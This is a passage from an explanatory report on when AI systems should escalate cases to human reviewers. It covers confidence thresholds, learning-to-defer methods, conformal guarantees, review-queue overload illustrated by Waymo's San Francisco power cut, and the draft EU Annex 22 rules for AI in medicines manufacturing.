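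Yu and colleagues found that calibration can matter more than a better ranking of risky cases. As the previous section described, their combination of six signals ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence. But the cost rule did better with confidence alone, at 0.416 per day with 31.0% of days reviewed, compared with 0.567 and 44.0% for the combination. The 1% cut-off requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities, and the researchers had only 1,195 examples for fitting them, of which about 8% were errors.

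The result reversed for a model deliberately made overconfident. Plain confidence then had a cost of 1.478 per day, compared with 0.566 for the combination. Most of that advantage seems to come from recalibration. Across 12 other models, the combination beat a simple recalibrated confidence score on seven, but its average cost was slightly higher.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

When nobody can quantify the harm of an error, a risk-coverage curve shows the coverage and selective risk at each possible threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without escalation, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A team can draw the curve by sorting past cases with known answers from most to least confident, then recording both numbers as the threshold moves down the list.

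Doku tested this on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records. A model assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways and gave a confidence score. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures and assume a threshold at the bottom of each confidence band.

| Confidence | Stays | Error rate in this band | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
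| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 6.1% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 13.9% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 35.2% | 15.3% | 24.8% |
| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 64.1% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 76.9% | 100% | 65.2% |

Each row is a possible operating point, which consists of a limit and the resulting coverage and risk. A hospital that wants a selective risk below 15% would set the limit at 0.65. The system would then handle 6.6% of stays alone and get 11.1% of those wrong.

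Selective risk is an average, so it can stay low even when one group of cases has a high error rate. Lowering the limit to 0.47 keeps the selective risk just under 25%, but the 869 stays that it adds have an error rate of 35%. The cost rule applies to the added cases, so each band's own error rate should be compared with the cut-off. With a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, the cut-off is 15% and the top two bands pass. With a perfect reviewer, the cut-off is 5% and the top band as a whole fails. Only a narrower group would pass, such as the 0.9% of stays with a confidence of at least 0.95, which had an error rate of 1.4%.

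### When a stricter limit helps

Doku gives the exact condition under which a stricter confidence limit makes the released cases more accurate, as people usually assume it does. For any two limits, the cases between them must be no more accurate, on average, than the cases above the higher one. The cases released under the lower limit consist of both groups, so their accuracy is a weighted average of the two. If the middle group is more accurate, removing it lowers the average.

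Doku calls such a middle group an inversion zone. He acknowledges that the condition nearly restates what a good confidence score is, but it is easy to check on past cases. In the table above, the error rate rises in every row, so there is no inversion between the bands.

A badly built score can cause an inversion. Doku first used hand-picked weights to sort browsing sessions in Criteo, an online advertising dataset, by how likely they seemed to lead to a purchase. Low-confidence sessions led to a purchase 9.31% of the time, but medium-confidence ones did so only 6.92% of the time. When he fitted a standard statistical model to the same features, purchase rates rose with confidence, from 4.79% for low to 7.56% for medium and 14.48% for high.

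A signal can also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty, which is harder to fix. Doku's test on movie ratings used the amount of past data as the signal, but tastes drifted over time. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none.

The same kind of signal worked when the problem was missing data. For users with no past ratings, Doku used the number of ratings each movie had received, and the error fell at every step, from 1.057 to 1.012. These differences are small, and the failure under changing tastes comes from a single dataset. Still, the results suggest that a limit on the number of similar training images might help with a rare scanner but do little after a change in the nodule guideline.

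### Testing a limit on held-out cases

A threshold may perform well on the cases used to choose it only by chance. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test for this in *READY or Not*. They ran 16 AI systems on each of 750 clinical audits, in which an AI agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used each system's stated confidence as the escalation signal.

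The quantity they tested was the reliability of the AI and the reviewer together:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of released cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's accuracy

No clinician reviewed the escalated audits. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. The procedure had four steps:

1. Split the audits at random into two halves of 375.
2. On one half, find the limit that needs the least review while keeping the estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above the target.
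3. Freeze the limit and apply it to the other half.
4. Accept the limit only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound on reliability is above the target.

For Claude Sonnet 5, with a reliability target of 76%, the chosen limit escalated 29.6% of the held-out audits. About 84% of the released audits were right, so the estimated reliability was 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 85.6%. The limit passed because the lower bound on reliability, 82.6%, was above the target.

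Over a range of targets, 95% of the chosen limits passed with the margin from the second step, and 46% passed without it. At the 76% target, the only limit that failed was the one for GLM-5.2, whose estimated reliability was 76.2% but whose lower bound was 72.5%. If a limit fails, the developer can't adjust it and retest it on the same audits, because those audits would then have helped to choose it.

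The results also show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the first half, 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4's confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5), and its chosen limit escalated 39.2% of audits. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and this AUC were almost uncorrelated.

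Such comparisons can seem more clear-cut than they are when they use a single target. Some systems stated only a few different confidence values, which left few possible limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and the only limit that met the target on the first half of the audits sent every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better, but it needed almost twice as much review because its nearest available limit was much stricter than necessary.

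If reviewers get 90% of cases right, as assumed, and the released cases are less accurate than that, no limit can raise reliability above 90%. The researchers therefore calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each limit would still pass, which was 68% for Claude Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A hospital using GPT-5.6-Luna would need strong evidence that its reviewers reach 90%.

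### Learning whom to ask

A confidence limit takes no account of what the reviewer is good at. With learning to defer, developers train a rule that decides, case by case, whether the model or a person should answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the approach in 2018 and trained the model and the rule together. For each training case, the loss is:

(1 − d) × model's loss + d × (reviewer's loss + k)

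Here d is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and k is again the cost of a review. Training both parts together lets the model concentrate on the cases it will keep.

Standard training can't minimise this loss directly, because d jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no gradient to follow. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smooth substitute that adds "defer" to the classifier's possible answers. They proved that the substitute is consistent, which means minimising it leads to the best deferral decisions, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

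The main obstacle is the training data. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard requirement as the input, the correct answer and each expert's prediction for every case. For the chest model, this means films that the network's radiologists have read and whose correct reading is known, perhaps from a later CT scan. These must include enough unfamiliar films to show which radiologists read them well. If radiologists will see the AI's draft when they review a film, their accuracy without it may be misleading.

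A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, but it can use post-hoc methods, which train only the deferral rule. The most direct of these methods trains a small second model to predict the difference between the original model's and the expert's chances of being right.

Soen and colleagues developed an alternative that uses two reweighted copies of the training data. One copy weights each case by exp(−loss/γ), where the loss is the model's and γ is an adjustable constant. The other uses the same formula with the expert's loss. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ is 0.5, a case the model gets right has a weight of 1 and one it gets wrong has a weight of about 0.14. A small network learns to tell the two copies apart. A new film goes to the expert if it looks more typical of the expert's copy. The hospital can later change the threshold for sending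 films to the expert without retraining the network.

Soen and colleagues compared post-hoc methods on medical images and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Other neural networks, usually larger ones, served as the experts. The methods performed similarly on clean data but differed when the researchers corrupted the training labels, made some classes rare, or gave the expert little training outside its speciality.

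Deferring the cases where the model was least confident worked very badly with a specialist expert on images of skin lesions. This fits the cost rule, since a case that is hard for the model may be even harder for the expert. Predicting the difference in accuracy did well on that test but failed with a specialist on tissue images. The reweighting method was more consistent, though not the best on every test. None of the experts were people, so the experiments are evidence about the methods but not about radiologists.

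Yu and colleagues tested two learned deferral rules on familiar river data. The rules cost 1.048 and 1.310 per day, compared with 0.416 for plain confidence. However, they trained the rules on only 707 days with simulated experts, and kept the classifier fixed, although the original methods train it too. A network with little data on its own reviewers should probably start with a calibrated confidence threshold.

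Montreuil and colleagues extend learning to defer so that the rule also chooses what information the expert receives. It might send the girl's film to a general radiologist with her earlier films attached, or to a paediatric radiologist without them. The rule picks the pair of expert and information with the lowest expected loss plus fees. If the two choices are trained as separate parts of one loss, the rule can pick the wrong expert, because an expensive source of information that nobody would use can still count against the expert it belongs to. They therefore estimate the error of each pair, and they report lower losses than the alternatives on a fact-checking task and one other dataset.

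### Which cases are most worth reviewing

If reviewers can't read every escalated film, sending them the riskiest ones first may not help the most. The benefit of a review follows from the cost rule:

saving = (r − e) × C − k

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong on one film and the radiologist has a 30% chance. With the same costs as before, a review saves 10 − 5 = 5. On another film, the chances are 20% and 2%, so a review saves 18 − 5 = 13. Reviewing the second film saves more, even though the model is half as likely to be wrong on it.

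Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways to choose 144 of 720 answers for review. The answers were to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and the researchers had inserted errors into half of them, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. One method ranked the answers by the estimated risk of error. The other multiplied that risk by how easily a reviewer could correct the error from the evidence and by how serious the error was.

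Both rankings filled almost the whole review budget with wrong answers. The risk ranking left 60.5% of the 360 errors unreviewed, and the other left 60.0%, the lowest possible share. But the evidence was sufficient to correct only about 43 of the errors the risk ranking selected, compared with about 102 of those the other selected. After corrections, 88% of the errors remained with the risk ranking and 72% with the other.

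Despite this gain, the second ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In the main example, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, an error that is hard to correct. The gain also disappeared when the researchers increased the errors' assumed correctability by 0.2.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the hospital. Park and colleagues used no human reviewers, and their scoring gave credit only for errors that a fixed rule could correct. A radiologist who rejects a false "no acute findings" has prevented harm even if she needs another scan to find the right answer. The general point still applies, because a review is useful only to the extent that it improves the outcome.

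### Why guarantees fail on unfamiliar cases

Some methods choose a limit that comes with a statistical guarantee. One of these, conformal risk control, extends the conformal approach from the previous section. Suppose the network wants at most 1% of all films to be both released and wrong. It takes 999 films with known readings, counts the released errors at each limit, and chooses the loosest limit for which

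(released errors + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.01

The limit must therefore release no more than nine wrong reports among the 999 films. The 1 is added in case the next film's report is wrong too.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 films and the new one is equally likely. The new film is then no more likely to be an error than any other. At most ten of the 1,000 films are errors, so the new film has at most a 1% chance of being one, averaged over the calibration sets that the network might have drawn.

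A toddler's film breaks this assumption if the calibration films are all from adults. Suppose the chance of a released error is 1% for adults and 20% for toddlers, a difference the network could not detect from the adult films alone. If the network buys a children's clinic and toddlers become 10% of its patients, the overall rate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the promised maximum.

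The guarantee can also hold while the error rate for a small group is high. If toddlers had made up 1% of both the calibration films and the new ones, releasing wrong reports for a fifth of them would have added only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the network could still have met its 1% target.

The guarantee in this example covers released errors as a share of all films. Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise when the limit gets stricter, as Doku's inversions show. A method called Learn then Test handles this by testing each candidate limit as a hypothesis, but its usual guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same population. The confidence bound that Chatrath and colleagues used makes the same assumption. Their random split provides good evidence about more audits of the same kind but none about a new hospital.

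Doku notes that many researchers have adapted conformal methods to data that change over time. One approach gives more weight to calibration films that resemble the current ones. This can work if children are underrepresented in the calibration set, but not if they are absent from it, because weighting cannot supply the missing information.

Another approach updates the limit as results come in, making it stricter after errors and looser after correct answers. This can keep the average error rate near a target over a long period, even if the data drift. But the network would need the correct readings soon after the reports are released, even for reports that no radiologist saw. Meeting the target on average over a year also does little to protect the first toddlers who arrive.

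Updating the limit also doesn't fix a signal that ranks cases poorly. Doku divided 20,000 movie ratings from his drift test into four blocks and, after the first, reset the limit for each block using the previous block. The average error was 1.032 stars with the updated limits and 1.028 with the original ones. Updating the limits didn't reduce the error because the signal contained too little information about changing tastes.

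### A fixed fallback for unfamiliar cases

If no probability estimate can be trusted for an unfamiliar film, the network can decide in advance how to handle it. Yu and colleagues did this by combining the cost rule with the Mahalanobis distance. If a case was farther from the training data than 95% of the training cases, they set its error probability to at least 50%, whatever the model's confidence.

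The distance trigger would therefore change the decision on the girl's film, because it would raise the film's error probability from 4% to 50%, above every cut-off in the first table. The fallback also limits the expected cost. If a wrong report costs 100 and a review costs 5, an escalated film has an expected cost of 5 with a perfect radiologist and 15 with one who errs 10% of the time, however often the model errs on toddlers.

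The distance measure flagged all days at the ten new river stations, so the fallback sent them all to review, at a cost of 1 per day. Confidence alone escalated only 8% to 36% of days, although the model was wrong far more often than that at most stations. The fallback had the lowest cost at eight stations, and a learned deferral rule did at the other two. These results assume perfect reviewers with unlimited time.

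The fallback adds little to the daily cost on familiar data if the distance limit is reasonable. When Yu and colleagues varied the limit, the share of familiar days flagged ranged from 1.2% to 16.6%, and the daily cost rose from 0.565 to 0.593. But the fallback does not help with a film that looks ordinary.

It also does not rank the flagged cases by priority. In one test, simulated reviewers were right 95% of the time and had to review exactly half the days at the new stations. The average cost was 1.773 with the researchers' own ranking, 1.778 with plain confidence and 1.865 with no review.

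## What happens when more cases are escalated than people can review?

A trigger can flag films faster than radiologists can read them. The network then has to decide which films to review first and what happens to the others while they wait.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 1% of the day's 10,000 films are OOD, and the detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. The right-hand column of the table shows the same detector on the day the network starts using a new make of scanner, which raises the OOD share to 20%. As in the earlier example, the model misreads 20% of OOD films and 2% of the rest. Each review takes four minutes.

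| | Ordinary day | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| OOD films | 100 | 2,000 |
| OOD films flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Familiar films flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Total flags | 585 | 2,200 |
| Share of flags that are OOD | 15% | 82% |
| Wrong drafts among the flagged films | 28 | 368 |
| Review time | 39 hours | 147 hours |

On the ordinary day, only 15% of the flagged films are OOD. Familiar films outnumber unfamiliar ones by 99 to 1, so flagging 5% of them produces 495 false alarms, more than five times the number of OOD films caught. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while still catching as many OOD films would reduce the total to 189 flags and the review work to less than 13 hours. That would require a better detector, because loosening the limit on the same score would also miss more OOD films.

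If the network pays for 40 hours of review a day, enough for 600 films, its radiologists appear to have just enough time. Films would still often wait, because flags don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average time from flag to finished review is

s / (1 − u)

where s is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With four-minute reviews, this comes to 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 160 minutes at 97.5%, which is 585 films out of a possible 600. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply near full capacity.

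### One change can flag thousands of films

The new scanner raises the workload to 147 hours of review a day, but only 40 hours are available. This leaves 1,600 flagged films unread after the first day and 8,000 after five.

Past workloads would give little warning of this. OOD flags aren't independent, because one change, such as a new scanner, a software update that alters image contrast or an outbreak of an unusual infection, affects many films at once. If they were independent, and each film had a 5.85% chance of a flag, the daily total would fall between about 540 and 630 on 95% of days, and a capacity of 650 would almost always be enough.

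The radiologists run out of time during a surge, which is also when each review is more likely to prevent an error. About one flagged draft in six is wrong after the scanner change, compared with one in 21 on an ordinary day.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. The agent gives advice and doesn't drive the car.

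Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio can work because agents only answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously, but it depends on few cars having questions at the same time.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some signals went dark as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Cars wait until an agent responds, so some stayed at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according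 to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals in its account of a hearing in March 2026. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Its figure of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis seems to be a count of stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times.

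Waymo says that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and for congestion created by the power cut, so the backlog did not cause all of these stops. The filing doesn't give the number of confirmation requests or the response times, so the share that the backlog caused is unknown.

Most of the requests may have been unnecessary. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It says Waymo adopted the confirmation rule during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that the approach had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

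Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The surge had also delayed answers to first responders, and at the hearing the company described a new triage system for operational problems and more training for its emergency hotline staff. It declined to tell the city's supervisors when it would increase its operational capacity.

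There is little public evidence yet on how well these changes work. Waymo cars stalled again on 4 July 2026, but SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that the company blamed extreme traffic, not a backlog of requests.

### What should happen to a case while it waits

Every queue needs a default for what happens to a case until a reviewer reaches it. If the hospital releases the drafts by default, about 270 wrong reports will go out for the 1,600 films left over on the first day of the surge. If it holds the films, none of those drafts will reach a ward, but 1,600 patients will wait, including some with pneumonia.

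Waymo's cars stayed where they were by default. This is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of stopped cars can block a city's traffic, including its ambulances. A default therefore has to be safe when it applies to many cases at once, which developers can't check by testing one case at a time.

Because the radiologists are already overloaded, a better default would be to send the three-year-old's film to the ward at once, without the AI's draft and clearly labeled as unread by a radiologist. The emergency doctor could then read the film and treat the girl on that basis until the radiologist's report arrives. The doctor may be less accurate than a radiologist, but would not be misled by the AI's false "no acute findings".

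An expiry time limits how long the default can last. The network might allow 30 minutes for an emergency film and a day for a routine one. When the time runs out, the software passes the film to someone else, such as an on-call radiologist at another hospital. It should not release the draft, because a long queue isn't evidence that the draft is right.

Letting queries expire also removes those that no longer need an answer. During the San Francisco power cut, police officers took over some intersections. An earlier query from a car about the dark signal is of little use once an officer is directing traffic.

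### Setting a review budget

A review budget limits how much work the trigger may send to reviewers. The easiest version escalates the 600 highest-scoring films each day and releases the rest. This protects the radiologists' time, but on the day of the new scanner it releases 1,600 films that the detector flagged. A safer budget limits only how many films the radiologists review and holds the other flagged films.

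Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how a system should escalate when each new case lengthens a queue. Their rule adds a waiting cost to the cost rule from the previous section. They assume that experts are always right, so the system should escalate when

r × C > k + w(b)

As before, r is the chance of an error, C is the cost of that error and k is the cost of a review. The new term, w(b), is the extra waiting cost of adding one case to a queue of b cases.

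Suppose that a wrong report still costs 100 and a review 5, and that each film's wait costs 0.1 for every review ahead of it. With an empty queue, the cut-off for the chance of error is 5%, as before. With 100 films in the queue, a new film's wait costs 10, so the cut-off rises to 15%. With 500 films in the queue, it is 55%. The new film also delays later ones, and counting that delay raises the cut-off further.

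This rule would do badly in the scanner surge. Films from the new scanner have a 20% chance of error, so the rule would stop escalating them once 150 films were waiting. It would then release most of the day's new-scanner films, and one in five of those reports would be wrong. This happens because the rule's only alternative to review is releasing the model's answer, which is also what happens when the queue is full. Some hospitals could instead hold the film without releasing the model's draft.

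In the model, cases also arrive independently and always come from the same distribution, so it can represent a busy hour but not a surge with a common cause.

Under those assumptions, taking the queue into account matters. Saketos and colleagues used a small language model and 50,000 medical exam questions to compare their method with one that ignored the queue. The two performed about equally well when the experts could finish each case before the next arrived. When the experts were slower and cases accumulated, the method that ignored the queue performed much worse.

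They also point out that a system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the system overestimates its accuracy early on, it may stop escalating similar cases and never get the evidence to correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using a low accuracy estimate wherever it has had little feedback. Likewise, a hospital that released films without expert review because the queue was long would miss the errors that could show the release was a mistake.

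Some of this research uses "budget" in a different sense. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) limits how often developers consult experts while training a deferral rule. Its method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual expert queries. This could save radiologists' time before a system goes into use, but it doesn't shorten the queue afterwards.

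### Deciding which cases come first

The previous section ranked films by how much harm a review would prevent. When films wait in a queue, the network also has to consider how much of that benefit patients would lose through delay. A possible collapsed lung should go ahead of a possible slow-growing nodule, even if reviewing either right away would prevent the same amount of harm.

Cases can also depend on each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could require freeing particular cars first. A human agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to proceed when it has nowhere to go.

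When many cases share a cause, investigating the cause can be more efficient than reviewing each case. With Waymo's new regional setting, one decision that an area has lost power replaces many separate confirmations. Radiologists could similarly read a random 150 films from the new scanner, which would take ten hours. If all 150 drafts were right, the model's error rate on that scanner would very probably be below about 2%, and the network could consider treating those films as familiar. If the true error rate were 20%, the radiologists would find about 30 wrong drafts and know that the network shouldn't release any reports from that scanner automatically.

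### Stopping when the escalation rate jumps

The number of flags is a useful signal because a sudden increase usually means that something has changed for many cases. If films arrived evenly around the clock, the hospital would have about 24 flags an hour on an ordinary day and 92 with the new scanner. An ordinary hour would very rarely have as many as 45 by chance. An alarm set at 45 flags an hour would go off about half an hour after the new scanner came into use, although a real limit would have to allow for busy mornings.

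The alarm needs a planned response. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge, and its new alert should let staff act sooner. At the hospital, the software could immediately stop releasing reports from any scanner with an unusual number of flags while still releasing reports from the others.

Stopping the model prevents wrong reports, but radiologists would then have to read all 2,000 films from the new scanner, which would take 133 hours. Waymo could reduce the number of questions by taking its cars off the road. The hospital can't send its patients away, but it could go back to the old scanner until the developer has tested the model on the new one.

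If going back isn't possible, the network needs reserve staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued after the power cut that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Koopman wants companies to prove in advance that they can handle an earthquake. The hospital's equivalent would be a drill in which the trigger flags 2,200 films in a day.

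Asking the existing reviewers to work faster is riskier, since they may make more mistakes. Robotaxi companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote agent, but Senator Markey's office notes that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

### How the queue affects the reviewers

Even reviewers with enough time may become less careful when most alerts are false, a problem known as alert fatigue. On the ordinary day in the example, about 95% of the flagged drafts are right, so a radiologist who approves 95% of them may be reading every film closely or approving drafts without looking. The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, is ambiguous for the same reason. A rate of 95% would suggest inattention if most alerts were justified, but here it could be appropriate.

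*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises visual search studies in which people overlooked more targets when targets made up no more than 10% of the images. This "prevalence effect" has appeared in laboratory tasks, in simulated airport screening with trained staff and in real breast cancer screening. Only 5% of the flagged films in the example have wrong drafts, so radiologists might miss some of those drafts for the same reason.

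Pesenti and colleagues then studied how deferral changes the mix of cases reviewers see. They applied three deferral methods to the task of detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. About 3% of the training films showed the condition. When the methods deferred 10% of all films, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with pneumothorax. If the condition was equally rare in the test films, it would have made up 12% to 16% of the reviewers' queue. Here deferral made the queue more balanced than the original films, but with other datasets and training mixes it can make one class dominate.

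To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 226 volunteers to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". A deferral method had referred all the pictures to people. One group saw an even mix of the two classes, and in the other groups one class made up 90% of the pictures.

The volunteers did worse on the common class, which is the opposite of the prevalence effect. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when most of the pictures showed smooth galaxies, 72% with an even mix, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. Accuracy didn't decline over the 150 pictures, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

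Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the volunteers expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, people who switched to a different answer after a long run were more often wrong. This analysis was exploratory. The volunteers were not experts, did not see an AI's draft and got no feedback. A radiologist who knows how common each disease is may not have the same expectations.

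If the effect does occur in radiologists, a radiologist who has approved 40 drafts in a row might start to reject correct ones, whereas the prevalence effect would make her miss wrong ones. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. The network could do this by showing its radiologists what share of recent flagged drafts turned out to be wrong, and updating that figure when a new scanner raises it from one in 21 to one in six.

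## What triggers do regulated sectors and deployed products use?

Medicines regulators, hospitals, carmakers and software developers have all had to decide when an automated system should hand a case to a person. The table compares four settings. The last row, an Arizona health insurance law, is a contrast because it requires human review regardless of the software's confidence level.

| Setting | What fires the trigger | Who reviews | Time allowed | If nobody responds |
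|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines manufacturing (draft EU rules) | Very low confidence, if the manufacturer chooses to use an "undecided" outcome | Not specified in the draft | No limit in the draft | Left to the manufacturer |
| Chest X-rays | Anything except a high-confidence normal | A radiologist | The hospital's usual reporting time | The film waits |
| Automated motorway driving | The limits of the intended domain, a fault or an absent driver | The driver | At least 10 seconds, except in a severe failure | The car stops |
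| Coding agents with permission prompts | The type of action, such as running a command | The user | No limit | The agent waits |
| Insurance denials in Arizona | Any denial on grounds of medical necessity | The insurer's medical director | No limit in the act | The insurer can't issue the denial |

Only the driving rules fix both how long the person has and what the machine does after that.

### Medicines manufacturing

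Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that medicines factories must follow. From July to October 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft Annex 22 to these rules. The draft covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be a camera system that inspects filled vials and accepts or rejects each one.

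The manufacturer starts by defining the input sample space, PIC/S's term for the intended domain. Clause 3.1 requires the manufacturer to list common and rare variations and to identify the model's limitations and any inputs that might be erroneous or biased. For the vials, the document might note that condensation on the glass can look like a crack. Under clause 3.2, the manufacturer also divides the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by site or equipment. Each subgroup needs enough test data, so that poor performance on one production line is visible even when the average result is good.

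Clause 9.2 contains the trigger, a confidence threshold that can lead to the "undecided" outcome mentioned in the first section. The draft gives no number for "very low" and doesn't specify who handles an undecided vial or how soon. A factory can throw the vial away, an easy solution that a hospital doesn't have.

To set a sensible threshold, the manufacturer needs to know how confidence relates to accuracy. Clause 9.1 calls for logging the confidence score for each prediction, but only during testing. A factory could meet that clause and still have no scores from routine production to compare with the test results.

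Clause 10.4 requires the manufacturer to check regularly, after approval, whether the inputs still fall within the sample space, and to define metrics for drift. Because this monitoring happens after the fact, it may reveal that a new supplier's glass has a different tint, but it doesn't stop the first tinted vial from going through.

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover human review. The manufacturer may test the model less if an operator makes the final decision with the model's help. In return, the manufacturer must state the operator's responsibility in the intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model, a person may have to review or test every output.

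Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, thinks the operator's side of this exchange is harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, he describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations. The quality team approved every rating. Months later, a periodic review showed that one site's deviations had always been rated low or medium, although some should have been high.

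The developer had trained the tool on data from a factory for sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a lower rating when it didn't find them. The simplest trigger for this case is a rule about the intended domain that escalates outputs for any site not in the training data. The client adopted a similar rule, which requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. A confidence limit may not have helped, since nothing in Bhandari's account suggests that the tool's confidence was low.

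### The debate over language models

The draft excludes both language models and other generative AI from critical uses. The stated reason is that these models are probabilistic, so identical inputs may give different outputs. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to *Summary notes* (2026) from a meeting between the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and industry. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many stakeholders objected to banning particular technologies and preferred rules based on the intended use and its risk.

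EMA then organised a two-day workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether guardrails could make language models acceptable. The questions in its programme, *Good manufacturing practice*, include what would ensure timely escalation when a guardrail fails or detects uncertainty, how much human oversight is still necessary with guardrails in place, and whether any critical decisions are unsuitable for language models under every combination of guardrails and oversight.

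Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that the "undecided" outcome suits these models poorly. It requires a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, and token probabilities are a poor guide to that. Users also can't prove that their test cases were absent from the training text. A vendor may change a hosted model without telling the factory, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

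The objection to confidence scores is strong for free text but weaker for a language model that picks from a fixed list. For instance, Johann Emmanuel Li's model for reading clinical trials had well-calibrated probabilities on articles like those it was trained on. Randomness seems a weaker reason for the exclusion than the other two. A developer can remove most of it by having the model always choose the most probable token. The model may then repeat the same wrong answer, but so can a deterministic vial-inspection system.

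Drapeau instead proposes qualifying the reviewer and the system together. A reviewer would qualify for one task with one version of one system, and would have to qualify again if any of these changed. This addresses vendor updates, provided the vendor announces them. However, it makes safety depend even more on the reviewer, and Drapeau acknowledges that automation bias makes errors in a finished document hard to spot.

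No final text had appeared by 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article, so the exclusion was still the published position. Drapeau reports that EMA's inspectors aim to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, list publication for early 2027.

### A factory without a trigger

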